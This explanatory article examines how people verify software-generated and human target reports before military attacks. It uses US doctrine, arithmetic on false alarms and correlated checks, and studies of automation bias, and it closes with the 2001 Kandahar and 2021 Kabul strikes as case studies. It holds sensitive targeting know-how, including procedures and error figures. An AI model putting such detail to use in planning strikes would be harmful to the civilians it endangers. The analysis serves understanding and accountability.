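# Human verification of automated target reports in military operations

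## How a battlefield report becomes an attack

Human verification of automated target reports means people checking, before an attack, what software has found, merged, ranked or written about a target. A report here is any statement that something is at a place, whether from a drone, a database, a computer program or a soldier with a radio. Many people who decide to fire on a distant target never see it. They depend on a reporting chain, the sequence of people and systems a report passes through before someone decides to attack. Armed forces now use software at many points in that chain.

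Gunners relied on other people's reports long before targeting software existed. Early gun crews had to see what they were shooting at, mainly because nobody could yet observe at long range and pass word back to the guns, according to a U.S. Marine Corps handbook for observers. Once artillery fired over hills, the person who saw the target and the person who fired at it were kilometres apart, and armies needed procedures to connect them. The United States has released much of its procedure, so most of the detail that follows comes from American doctrine.

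### An observer's call for fire

An observer on a ridge might see three armoured vehicles stop beside a farm. The gun crews are several kilometres behind the ridge and cannot see the farm, so the observer sends a message to the fire direction centre. This team works out how the guns must point to hit that spot and sends the crews their commands. The U.S. Marine Corps manual on observed fire compares the observer to the eyes of the system and the centre to its brain.

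The message is a call for fire, and it has six elements in a fixed order. In the US Army version, as explained by the educational website Honest MOS, the observer sends it in three short transmissions. The first gives the observer's call sign, the kind of mission and the way the observer will state the target's location. The second gives the location, and the third describes the target and how the observer wants the guns to engage it. The centre reads each transmission back before the observer goes on. *Elements of the Call For Fire* describes much the same message for naval gunfire, sent in two transmissions with a read-back after each.

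An observer can state a location as a map reference, which is precise to about 100 metres with six figures and about 10 metres with eight. The observer can also give a distance and direction from a point that both the observer and the centre already know, or from the observer's own position, which works only if the centre knows where the observer is.

The read-back catches mishearing and very little else. If the observer has taken the wrong reference off the map, the centre will read it back and the observer will confirm it.

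Adjustment is a better test. Unless the observer is confident of the location, the guns fire a round or two first and the observer watches where they burst. If a shell lands 200 metres beyond the vehicles and 50 metres to the right, the observer sends "left 50, drop 200". When the bursts are close enough, the observer asks for fire for effect, which is the full attack. The bursts are new evidence about the location because the observer sees them on the ground and doesn't have to rely on the map. They are much weaker evidence about the description. If the vehicles are friendly, or are tractors, adjustment will bring the shells accurately down on them unless the same observer looks again and notices the mistake.

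Air attacks close to friendly troops also depend on someone in a forward position. *JP 3-09*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's US doctrine on fire support, explains that a specially certified service member called a joint terminal attack controller directs the aircraft from there.

### Where the target is, and what it is

Target location error is the distance between a target's reported and true positions. *Target Location Error (TLE)*, a teaching page from the US Air Force Academy, splits it into a horizontal and a vertical part. The horizontal part is √(N² + E²), where N and E are the errors to the north and to the east. A report that is 30 metres off to the north and 40 metres off to the east is 50 metres off on the ground, and may also give the wrong height.

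Gunners plan with standard values for the error in a target's location. The U.S. Marine Corps gunnery manual lists four classes of methods for finding a target, with errors of 0, 75, 150 and 250 metres. A forward observer with a laser is in the zero class, though zero can only be a planning figure because every instrument has some error. Counterbattery radar, which tracks shells in flight to find the gun that fired them, is in the 75-metre class.

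These figures are circular errors probable, which means that only half of the results fall inside the stated radius. The other half matter a good deal when there are houses nearby. If the errors follow a bell curve and scatter equally in all directions, a circle needs about 1.8 times the radius to hold 90 per cent of them, or roughly 137 metres for the 75-metre class and 456 metres for the 250-metre class. A location error in metres is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses, because some military sources quote a 90 per cent figure directly, and in three dimensions, as *Target Location Error 90* (Wood, 2016) does in a caption from the US Army's Fort Sill.

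A report can give the exact location of a target and still be wrong about what is there. Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that a target is what the report claims. The definition in the main US manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), lists the means of identifying something (looking at it, picking up its electronic emissions, querying it with an identification signal, or using other physical measurements) but gives no percentage. Each US regional command sets its own procedures and requirements for positive identification under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a later edition. Lawyers have no number either, and Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussion of the subject tends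 to settle for "certain enough".

### A planned target

The second report moves much more slowly. Suppose an analyst sees a walled compound with a guard post and a vehicle park in satellite images, and concludes that it is a headquarters. If the command agrees that it may be worth attacking, staff open a target record, a database entry that records what the site is, where it is and why forces may attack it. In US practice, the record has an identifying number and an electronic folder for images, intelligence and legal notes. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder as the evidence that a building is, say, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians.

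Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with the right producer code can create, update or delete entries in the part of the national database that holds validated intelligence. Other users submit nominations and requests for changes, which a responsible organisation then reviews. This keeps out careless edits, but somebody who spots an outdated entry may have to wait for somebody else to correct it. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to the manual's warning, in bold type, that carelessness at this stage can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

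Two reviews with similar names come next. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Intelligence agencies do this when the commander asks, and their answers do not bind the commander. Target validation, usually done by a board or similar body, checks whether attacking the target is lawful and serves the operation. A target can pass validation because of a false description. For example, a board could approve an attack on a compound wrongly described as a headquarters, because attacking a headquarters would be lawful and useful.

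Staff must also avoid sites on the no-strike list, such as schools and hospitals, which forces may not attack. The regional command maintains the list. In the United States, it is stored in the same national database as the target records, which is convenient, but if the database is neglected, both the list and the records can be wrong. A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but someone must request its removal from the list before a strike.

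A certified analyst then measures the exact point to hit, in three dimensions, and specialists choose a weapon. Others estimate the collateral damage, or harm to nearby civilians and civilian property. The 2015 instruction sets out five levels of analysis, from a first screening to an estimate of casualties. In one of its listed revisions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who makes the estimate. The estimate therefore starts from the target as described. If the headquarters is actually a clinic, analysts may not count the patients inside as civilians.

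The commander approves, rejects or amends the resulting list of targets. Cases where the expected collateral damage exceeds a set limit go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. After orders go out, crews plan the mission and carry out the strike. Analysts then assess whether the weapon hit and what physical damage it did, and later whether the target and the larger system it belonged to still function. This can reveal a miss quickly, but it is harder to detect that a well-aimed bomb hit the wrong building, because analysts first look for destruction at the aimpoint and will find it even when the target was misidentified.

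### How much time there is to check

The compound went through deliberate targeting, which is for targets that planners know about and can schedule. The vehicles by the farm fall under dynamic targeting, which is for targets that turn up, or become worth attacking, during current operations, usually the present 24 hours. The steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "fix" step establishes the target's position and identity, and validation comes at the start of the "target" step.

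In their targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but concede that a dynamic target may get a less detailed description before the attack. The steps can also merge. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find, identify and attack something by itself, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

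The slow route allows more checking, but it can also rely on older information. Work on deliberate targets starts before hostilities do, so several offices may spend weeks or months on a folder, and the intelligence underlying it may be just as old. The observer on the ridge has only minutes, but is looking at the vehicles now. Under US doctrine, staff should confirm during execution that a planned target is still accurately located and still worth attacking, and intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns if much time has passed since validation. On-call targets combine the two routes, since planners prepare them in advance and a commander attacks them at short notice when they appear.

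### Five places where software enters

Computers have long been part of this work. In the 2018 manual's appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs urge commanders to automate steps where they can and note that no single tool covers the whole process. A reporting chain can include software at five points.

1. Detecting objects. Here the software is often a learned system, one whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image recogniser. It marks shapes in a picture as vehicles, launchers or people. The analyst gets an image with boxes and labels on it, and may or may not search the rest of the frame for what the software missed.

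2. Merging sensor feeds. A program decides that a radar track, a radio intercept and a truck in a video are the same thing. A wrong match gives one object the identity of another, and a tidy map symbol hides the join.

3. Storing and ranking targets. A database keeps the records, and a program may put them in order. The order settles what an officer looks at first and, on a busy day, what the officer never looks at.

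4. Writing the report. In its simple form this is a digital message that carries a location from a controller's tablet to an aircraft, which, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff point out, cuts down on copying errors. A language model can go further and compose the description itself from many sources.

5. Checking it. The US artillery's fire-control software already tests fire missions against the lines and zones that restrict where forces may shoot. That is a fixed rule, and one can list exactly what it covers. A learned system that judges whether the evidence supports a target is a different kind of checker, because nobody can write out such a list for it.

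One system can do several of these at once. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined but plausible case. The software combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target looks ready to move, the analyst asks again, and the software suggests a weapon that is already in the area but has a larger blast, along with a new damage estimate. Software like this is called a decision-support system. It gives people information or recommendations for a decision they still make.

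The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a simpler failure that does not require artificial intelligence. Weather data can pass from one machine to another and reach a planner who does not know whether a forecaster ever reviewed it. The planner may then accept a risk based on wrong or outdated figures without seeing any sign of a fault.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

"Human in the loop" means that nothing is attacked until a person approves it. The term does not specify whether that person sees the original image or only a label, how many seconds they have to look, or whether they can test the report other than by rereading it.

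Both of the attacks above had a human in the loop. The observer saw the vehicles, watched the first shells burst and could stop the attack. The commander who approved the strike on the compound probably saw none of the evidence first-hand, because under the US procedure staff condense each folder into a target brief, and planners then give the commander a summary of the plan. The commander's signature shows that someone accepted responsibility, but it is weak evidence that anyone compared the description with the building.

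Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that people wrongly treat decision-support systems as harmless because a human still decides. They say the systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue that the software has framed the choice before a person gets involved.

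Software filters what a commander sees, as do the human analysts who prepare a target folder. But software can produce far more targets than a staff can examine at the old pace, and it is harder to question. An officer can radio the observer to ask what the vehicles are doing now, or call the analyst to ask why they think the compound is not a school. Software may return a confidence score and a list of sources, but these help only if the officer has the time and access to open them.

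### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, an officer approves a strike on a school bus because the software labelled it a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. An analyst might clear a hospital as a target because the program that compares targets with the no-strike list raised no alert, when nobody had put the hospital on the list. Errors of omission are harder for the person making them to notice, because there is no output to disagree with.

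Deferring to software is not necessarily a bias. It may be sensible when the software is right far more often than the person, and someone who then overrides it on a hunch will do more harm. The opposite of overreliance is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues include a military case in which bias against automation caused harm, alongside their cases of overreliance. Warning people to distrust the computer can therefore push them from overreliance into algorithm aversion.

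Suppose software reports 100 enemy vehicles and is right about 90 of them. The other ten are false alarms, reports of a target where there is none. An officer who approves every report makes ten mistaken attacks. An officer who rejects every report makes no mistaken attacks but lets 90 real vehicles go. An officer who rejects ten reports at random will, on average, stop one false alarm and nine real targets. Each officer is a human in the loop, but none is checking whether the reports are right. To do better, the officer needs evidence that distinguishes the false alarms from the real vehicles, and the software's own report may not contain it.

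## How errors build up or cancel in a chain of reports

An officer with 100 reports, only ten of them false alarms, is in a fairly good position. Even good software can produce a much higher share of false alarms when targets are rare, because the share depends on how rare targets are as well as on how often the software errs. Simple arithmetic shows how that share changes as people check and merge reports. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual system.

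### Rare targets

Suppose software searches satellite images of 10,000 objects, 100 of which are missile launchers. It flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 5 per cent of everything else. That makes 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of its 585 flags are right.

An analyst then checks every flag, approving 95 per cent of the real launchers and rejecting 80 per cent of the false alarms. About 85 launchers and 99 false alarms get through, so more than half of the approved targets are not launchers. The analyst never sees the ten launchers that the software missed.

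Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result more quickly. Each report has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is when a target is there than when it isn't. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 for the software's flag and 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 for the analyst's approval. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios gives odds of 85.5 to 99, or a probability of about 46 per cent. The analyst's rates have to be those for objects the software has already flagged. These may be worse than the rates on a random sample, because an object that looks like a launcher to the software may well look like one to a person.

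With the same software and the same analyst, the results depend heavily on how common targets are:

| Targets among the objects | Flags that are right | Approved flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% |

A trial with equal numbers of launchers and tractors would therefore make this software look excellent. Air defence crews have worked with worse ratios than any in the table. In the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Defense Science Board figures in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. At that ratio, about one in 250 of the illustrative software's alarms would be correct.

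*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) works through a nearly identical example with an imaginary air cargo scanner. Developers are pleased that the scanner catches 90 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless items, but operators see that 85 per cent of its alarms are false. The paper's remedy is to check only the flagged items with a second, more complex and expensive scanner. This scanner passes 88 of the 90 real threats and just 20 of the 500 false alarms, so 81 per cent of the final alarms are right. The second scanner does much better than the analyst above mainly because it lets through 4 per cent of false alarms, while the analyst lets through 20 per cent.

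Operators may also stop listening to alarms. Cazares cites a 1987 attack that killed 37 sailors on a warship off Bahrain. Somebody had turned off an audible alarm because its frequent beeps were annoying, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning of an Iraqi jet appeared.

### Two checks that fail together

A second check can catch false alarms that the first one misses. If two analysts must both approve each flag, each lets 20 per cent of false alarms through, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both approve 4 per cent of the false alarms, or about 20 of the 495. They will also both approve about 81 launchers, so four in five approved targets will be real.

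More false alarms survive if the analysts tend to miss the same ones. The formula is:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Let p be each analyst's chance of missing a false alarm, and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With p = 0.2, about 59 false alarms get past both analysts at r = 0.5, and 99 at r = 1, where the second analyst catches none that the first missed. At r = 0.5, the second analyst would catch 80 per cent of all false alarms if shown every one, but only 40 per cent of those the first let through.

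This is a special case of a formula in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), which applies it to breast X-rays that a person reads with a computer's help. The formula multiplies the person's chance of missing a cancer by the computer's and adds the covariance, which measures how far the two chances rise and fall together from case to case.

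Two analysts' errors can be correlated even if the analysts never talk to each other. Suppose that 165 of the 495 false alarms are fuel lorries under camouflage nets and the other 330 are obvious mistakes. Each analyst, working alone, passes 60 per cent of the lorries and none of the obvious mistakes, which is 20 per cent of all the false alarms. Both analysts will pass 36 per cent of the lorries, or 59, the same number as at r = 0.5.

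Putting analysts in separate rooms therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check, meaning one whose errors don't tend to fall on the same items as the errors in the report it checks. Two analysts looking at the same picture can make a shared error, one that comes from relying on the same data, method or assumption. A different kind of evidence can help more than a second expert. In the example, r could be as low as −0.25, in which case no false alarm would get past both checks. Strigini and colleagues similarly argue that a computer aid especially good at finding the cancers people miss could be very useful, even if it were much worse at finding most others.

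The order of work also matters. If the person examines the X-ray before seeing the computer's marks, the marks can't influence that first judgement. Showing both together is faster, but Strigini and colleagues warn that the marks may then bias the person.

Data from breast screening show how strongly a second opinion can follow the first. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review breast X-rays after seeing the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI. The first readers raised 394 false alarms, and the second readers let 201 of them stand. Where the first reader had correctly found nothing, the second readers raised a false alarm in only 55 of 998 cases. These counts give a correlation of about 0.53 between the two readers' false alarms, close to the middle case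 above. Some of it may come from X-rays that are hard for everybody and some from the influence of the marks, but the counts can't separate the two because every second reader saw the marks.

Sossavi and colleagues found that the radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague. The radiologists corrected 19.1 per cent of errors when they knew who or what had made the marks, and 13.6 per cent when they did not.

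Errors shared by a human and an AI can be concentrated in a few cases, which an average correlation does not show. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists made 920 AI-assisted reviews of 115 cases. In 19 reviews, the pathologist and the AI both got the diagnosis wrong, and these errors came from only six cases. Pathologists had correctly diagnosed four of the six when they worked without the AI, so difficulty alone does not explain the shared errors.

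Using one AI to check another may not help much either. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested how well people and four AI models could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other but largely uncorrelated with people's.

### One report counted several times

Staff also merge reports, which risks counting the same evidence more than once. If an object has odds of 1 to 99 of being a launcher, three independent reports that it is one, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91 per cent. If the officer receives the same three messages but they all repeat one drone operator's observation, the correct odds are 10 to 99, or 9 per cent.

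A database search may return thousands of supporting items that contain only a handful of original observations. An outdated record, like the one behind the Minab school strike of February 2026, can appear in several documents, but the repetition is not further evidence that the record is correct.

In economics and psychology, correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's. If she already has more than half of the AI's evidence, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, a more capable AI can make her less accurate because she counts more evidence twice. Some distrust of the AI can then protect her accuracy.

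That prediction comes from a model, and the data behind it are less alarming. Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. The AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The experiment had too little overlap to establish how well people allow for it.

Sensor networks can duplicate data without anybody noticing. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the object-tracking software Stone Soup, simulates a network with two sensors. A central computer receives one sensor's data twice, once directly and once from another computer that has merged them with the other sensor's data. The central computer then reports less uncertainty than it would without the duplicate route, although the sensors have measured nothing more. Removing one link prevents the duplication.

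On a large network, nobody may know which link to remove. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, explain that when many vehicles and ground stations exchange processed estimates, it soon becomes impossible to track which sensor supplied what. Correlated errors can also have causes other than shared data. Sensors can interfere with each other, and two trackers that have never exchanged data can both make errors when the vehicle they are following brakes unexpectedly.

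In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a car and a truck track a van that is about to turn at a junction, and they exchange estimates of its position. When the car merges the estimates as if they were independent, its calculated uncertainty gradually becomes so small that it gives new measurements too little weight, and its estimate overshoots the turn.

Covariance intersection is a conservative rule for merging estimates when nobody knows how dependent they are. For a single number, such as a distance along a road, let P₁ and P₂ be the variances (average squared errors) of two estimates. The usual rule for independent estimates is:

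1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Covariance intersection uses a weighted average instead:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂, with w between 0 and 1

The weights add up to one, so information that both estimates share counts only once. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest example, two estimates with a variance of 1 each. Covariance intersection leaves the variance at 1, whereas the independent rule would halve it. If each report had a typical error of 50 metres, the estimate of the typical error in the merged position would be about 35 metres under the independent rule and 50 metres under covariance intersection.

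The cautious rule, covariance intersection, can still improve a position estimate when the sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 10 metres east–west but only 100 metres north–south, and the other is the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives about 14 metres in both directions, compared with 10 metres under the independent rule. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses covariance intersection for drones that share position estimates, because the drones may have seen the same things or be relaying each other's data.

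The rule protects against overconfidence only if the original estimates don't understate their errors, and it wastes information when the sources are independent. It is also designed for measurements, and a wrong description has no variance to put in the formula. One can still apply the same idea to the three launcher reports by giving each a weight of one third. The combined likelihood ratio is then 10 and the probability 9 per cent. That is right if the reports are three copies of one observation, but far too low if they are three independent observations, which would give 91 per cent. An officer who can't find out where the reports came from doesn't know which figure to use.

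### Minutes per target

Tracing a report to its origin takes time. The average time available is:

time per target = reviewers × minutes ÷ targets

Three analysts on an eight-hour shift have 1,440 minutes between them. If nobody takes a break, they can spend just under two and a half minutes on each of the 585 flags. If every flag needs two checks from the same three people, each check gets about 74 seconds. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can complete 96 in the shift, and the other 489 flags must wait or go through unchecked.

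Sorting the flags helps. If the analysts could dismiss the 330 obvious mistakes in 30 seconds each, they would have five minutes for each of the remaining 255 flags. But this works only if the flags that look like mistakes really are mistakes, and a hurried analyst may dismiss some launchers.

Each extra percentage point in the software's false alarm rate adds 99 flags to the workload, which is more than the total number of correct flags. Hospital laboratories have the same problem when checking for rare faults such as contaminated samples. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends reporting how many alerts a system generates and how much manual review they require, because a system can have good overall accuracy and still produce far too many alerts for staff to investigate.

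### Why people miss rare errors

People tend to miss rare things, even with enough time. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared half the time, and 30 per cent when they appeared 1 per cent of the time. Training does not remove the problem, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that it also affects radiologists and airport screeners.

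*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. The attempts that failed included making people respond more slowly and having two people search together.

Psychologists have more than one explanation for why people miss rare targets. People may start to demand more evidence before they report a target, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pool studies of this change in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Feedback might correct an overly strict standard of evidence, but an analyst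 whose mind has wandered may need a shorter work shift instead.

The quality of the software determines whether real targets or false alarms are rare among the reports an analyst checks. In the launcher example, 85 per cent of flags are false, so launchers are rare and the analyst is more likely to reject real ones out of habit. If better software raises 1,000 flags and only ten are wrong, false alarms are rare instead. An analyst who misses 30 per cent of them will let three through, while one who misses 7 per cent will usually let through one or none. These miss rates come from people looking for objects in pictures, and checking a written claim may be different. Still, three false alarms are far fewer than 99, so better software can leave fewer wrong approvals even if it makes the human check weaker.

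### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The examples treat error rates as fixed, but people's expectations can change them. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation, found that military observers' false alarms depended much more on whether they had learned to expect many targets than on how cluttered the scene was. Software error rates can be just as unstable. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the system's actual success rate was closer to 25 per cent. If the detection rate in the launcher example fell to 25 per cent and false alarms stayed the same, fewer than 5 per cent of the flags would be right.

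Nobody in the field knows the true number of targets. Cazares suggests estimating it roughly from past records or intelligence tips, and notes that the estimates will vary with time and place. An enemy can also distort any such estimate with decoys, which are designed to cause false alarms and may fool both the software and the analyst.

Testers need a list of objects to calculate even the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. In open country there may be no such list, and Cazares points out that one can't count how often a system was right to report nothing along a stretch of road. Without one, testers have to count false alarms per hour or per kilometre, and the calculations above no longer apply directly.

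The arithmetic also counts every false alarm equally. An attack on an empty lorry and an attack on a full school are each one error. A commander who knows only that 46 per cent of the approved targets are real cannot tell how harmful it would be to attack the others.

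## Human observers: the 2001 Kandahar bombing and the 2021 Kabul strike

Two American attacks in Afghanistan show how human observers can make different kinds of mistakes. Near Kandahar in 2001, an observer saw the right target but sent the wrong location. In Kabul in 2021, the people who decided to fire had the exact location but were mistaken about what was there.

### A battery change near Kandahar

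On 5 December 2001, a US Air Force combat controller north of Kandahar was directing aircraft against a Taliban outpost. He used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the outpost's coordinates for a B-52 bomber, and changed the receiver's battery during the mission. When the receiver restarted, it gave his own position as the aim point, according to Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*. He didn't realise this, and the bomber received his position as the target.

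The B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound bomb that steers itself to a set of coordinates. It hit a command post that held American soldiers and Afghan allies, including Hamid Karzai, who soon became Afghanistan's interim leader. The bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and injured 20 other Americans. The Daily Collegian's *Three killed in operations in Afghanistan* (2001) also reported five Afghan fighters dead and 18 wounded, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* reported six Afghan deaths.

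The battery explanation comes from an unnamed senior defence official cited by Loeb (2002) in the Washington Post article *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*. It does not fully account for the distance Pentagon officials gave on the day of the bombing, when they put the explosion about 100 metres from friendly troops, according to *Defense Department Report, December 5*. A bomb of this type should land within 13 metres of its coordinates, so either the controller was some way from the others or the early figure was wrong.

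A positioning receiver measures only its own position. To get a target's coordinates, somebody has to add the target's distance and direction to that position. Both positions are given as a latitude and a longitude, and they can look similar. If a target is two kilometres due north of the controller, its latitude differs from his by about 0.018 degrees.

StrategyPage (2002), a military news site, adds that the controller had calculated the target's location a few minutes earlier for Navy jets, in degrees, minutes and seconds, and then recalculated it in decimal degrees for the Air Force. If so, he already had a correct location to check the new one against, but the different formats made the two hard to compare. Few people in the middle of a battle would see at a glance that a latitude of 31° 45′ 30″ is the same as 31.7583°.

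Hardly any later step could have caught the mistake. A read-back would have repeated the same wrong coordinates. The bomber's crew were too high to be expected to recognise the people below. The bomb accurately hit the wrong place, and because only one was dropped, there was no trial round to adjust from.

A simple comparison of the target's coordinates with the controller's own position would have caught the error. Military officials told The Christian Science Monitor that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile, or about 400 metres, from such a bomb, and here the distance was zero. Anyone with both positions, or a very simple program, could have detected the problem without knowing anything about the Taliban.

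### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at a gate of Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people from the country. Three days later an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who led the regional command responsible, gave the official timeline at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them contradictory. The intelligence included repeated references to a white Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan affiliate of the Islamic State. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52.

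The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for a California-based aid group. He was in a Corolla, which is thought to be the most common car on Afghan roads. The drones followed him for eight hours. Khan later sued for and obtained 66 partly redacted pages of the command's investigation. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes how analysts interpreted what they saw. The table combines those pages with the official briefings and The New York Times's reporting from Kabul.

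| What the analysts saw | What they took it to mean | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|
| Men collect a bag at the first stop | Contact with ISIS-K; the airport attack had involved a computer bag | Ahmadi was picking up his boss's laptop |
| Men unload bags and jugs at a second compound | A match for a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | They were at the aid group's office |
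| The car makes many stops | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | Ahmadi was driving colleagues and running errands |
| Men load the boot with care | Explosives | They were loading water canisters |
| A man shuts a gate behind the car | An accomplice at a staging site | Ahmadi had come home |

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in a way that supports an existing belief. Each of these acts fitted the belief that the car was part of a plot, and each fitted an ordinary working day just as well. "To the strike cell, this all added up," McKenzie said, in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried. (A strike cell is an operations centre that directs attacks from a distance. This one was in Qatar.)

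A hypothetical example shows how weak clues can add up to high confidence. Suppose the odds that this was the attackers' car were 1 to 99 after the first stop, and analysts judged each of six later acts to be three times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. The odds would rise to 729 to 99, a probability of 88 per cent. If ordinary drivers do all six things as often as bombers do, the probability should have stayed at 1 per cent. Longer surveillance doesn't correct this mistake, because it gives analysts more acts to misread.

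Some of what the analysts saw should have counted against the theory. The car entered a shopping centre's garage and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, which would have been odd for a driver carrying explosives for the Taliban's enemies. One person told investigators that new intelligence indicated the airport attack had been delayed until the next day. Commanders also didn't know that the second compound was an aid group's office. They might have learned this from a list of aid offices, but not from aerial video.

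The warning may have been sound. Attackers fired rockets at the airport the next day from about 200 metres from the first compound, and Times journalists identified their vehicle as a white Toyota. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, told reporters that the drones never tracked the right Corolla. He thought the intelligence was probably correct but had been wrongly connected to that house and that car.

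### The child in the video

Ahmadi reached his family's courtyard at 4:51 pm, and the missile hit at 4:53. The commander wanted to strike while the car was parked, because an attack or a bomb in traffic could kill more people. According to the Times report in the NZ Herald, operators scanned the courtyard for "a few minutes" and saw only one other man, but by the official times they had two minutes at most. Seconds after the launch, they saw more figures approaching the car, too late to stop the strike.

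The strike killed three men and seven children, the youngest aged two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group. Said's team found a child visible in footage from two minutes before the launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he said, according to CBS News. His team had the advantage of knowing that children had been there. Other children may never have been on screen, since RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) reports that they were outside the frame of the drone's video.

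Analysts saw much more in the footage once they were looking for civilians. Khan found that they reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and, after two to three hours of frame-by-frame review, concluded that it had killed three children. In its first public statement, however, U.S. Central Command (2021) was confident of success and cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign of explosives in the car. Investigators later decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank. Officials had treated the fireball as evidence of the target's identity, but it showed only that something in the courtyard was flammable.

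### Many watchers, one expectation

Many people took part in this decision. Analysts and drone crews watched the car, the cell's commander weighed their assessments, and the general in charge on the ground asked several questions before he agreed. McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed and that the cell had checked what it saw against all available intelligence.

These checks were not independent. The watchers had the same warning in mind and relied on much the same video, and only people who already believed in the plot could answer the general's questions. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

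There were also few ways to raise doubts with the commander. Teams supporting the drones could give the strike cell extra context only through a secure chat, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Khan's reporting confirmed that a CIA drone, outside military control, was following the same car and that its video showed children moments before impact. The pages of the military investigation that Khan obtained mention a second drone but not what its video showed.

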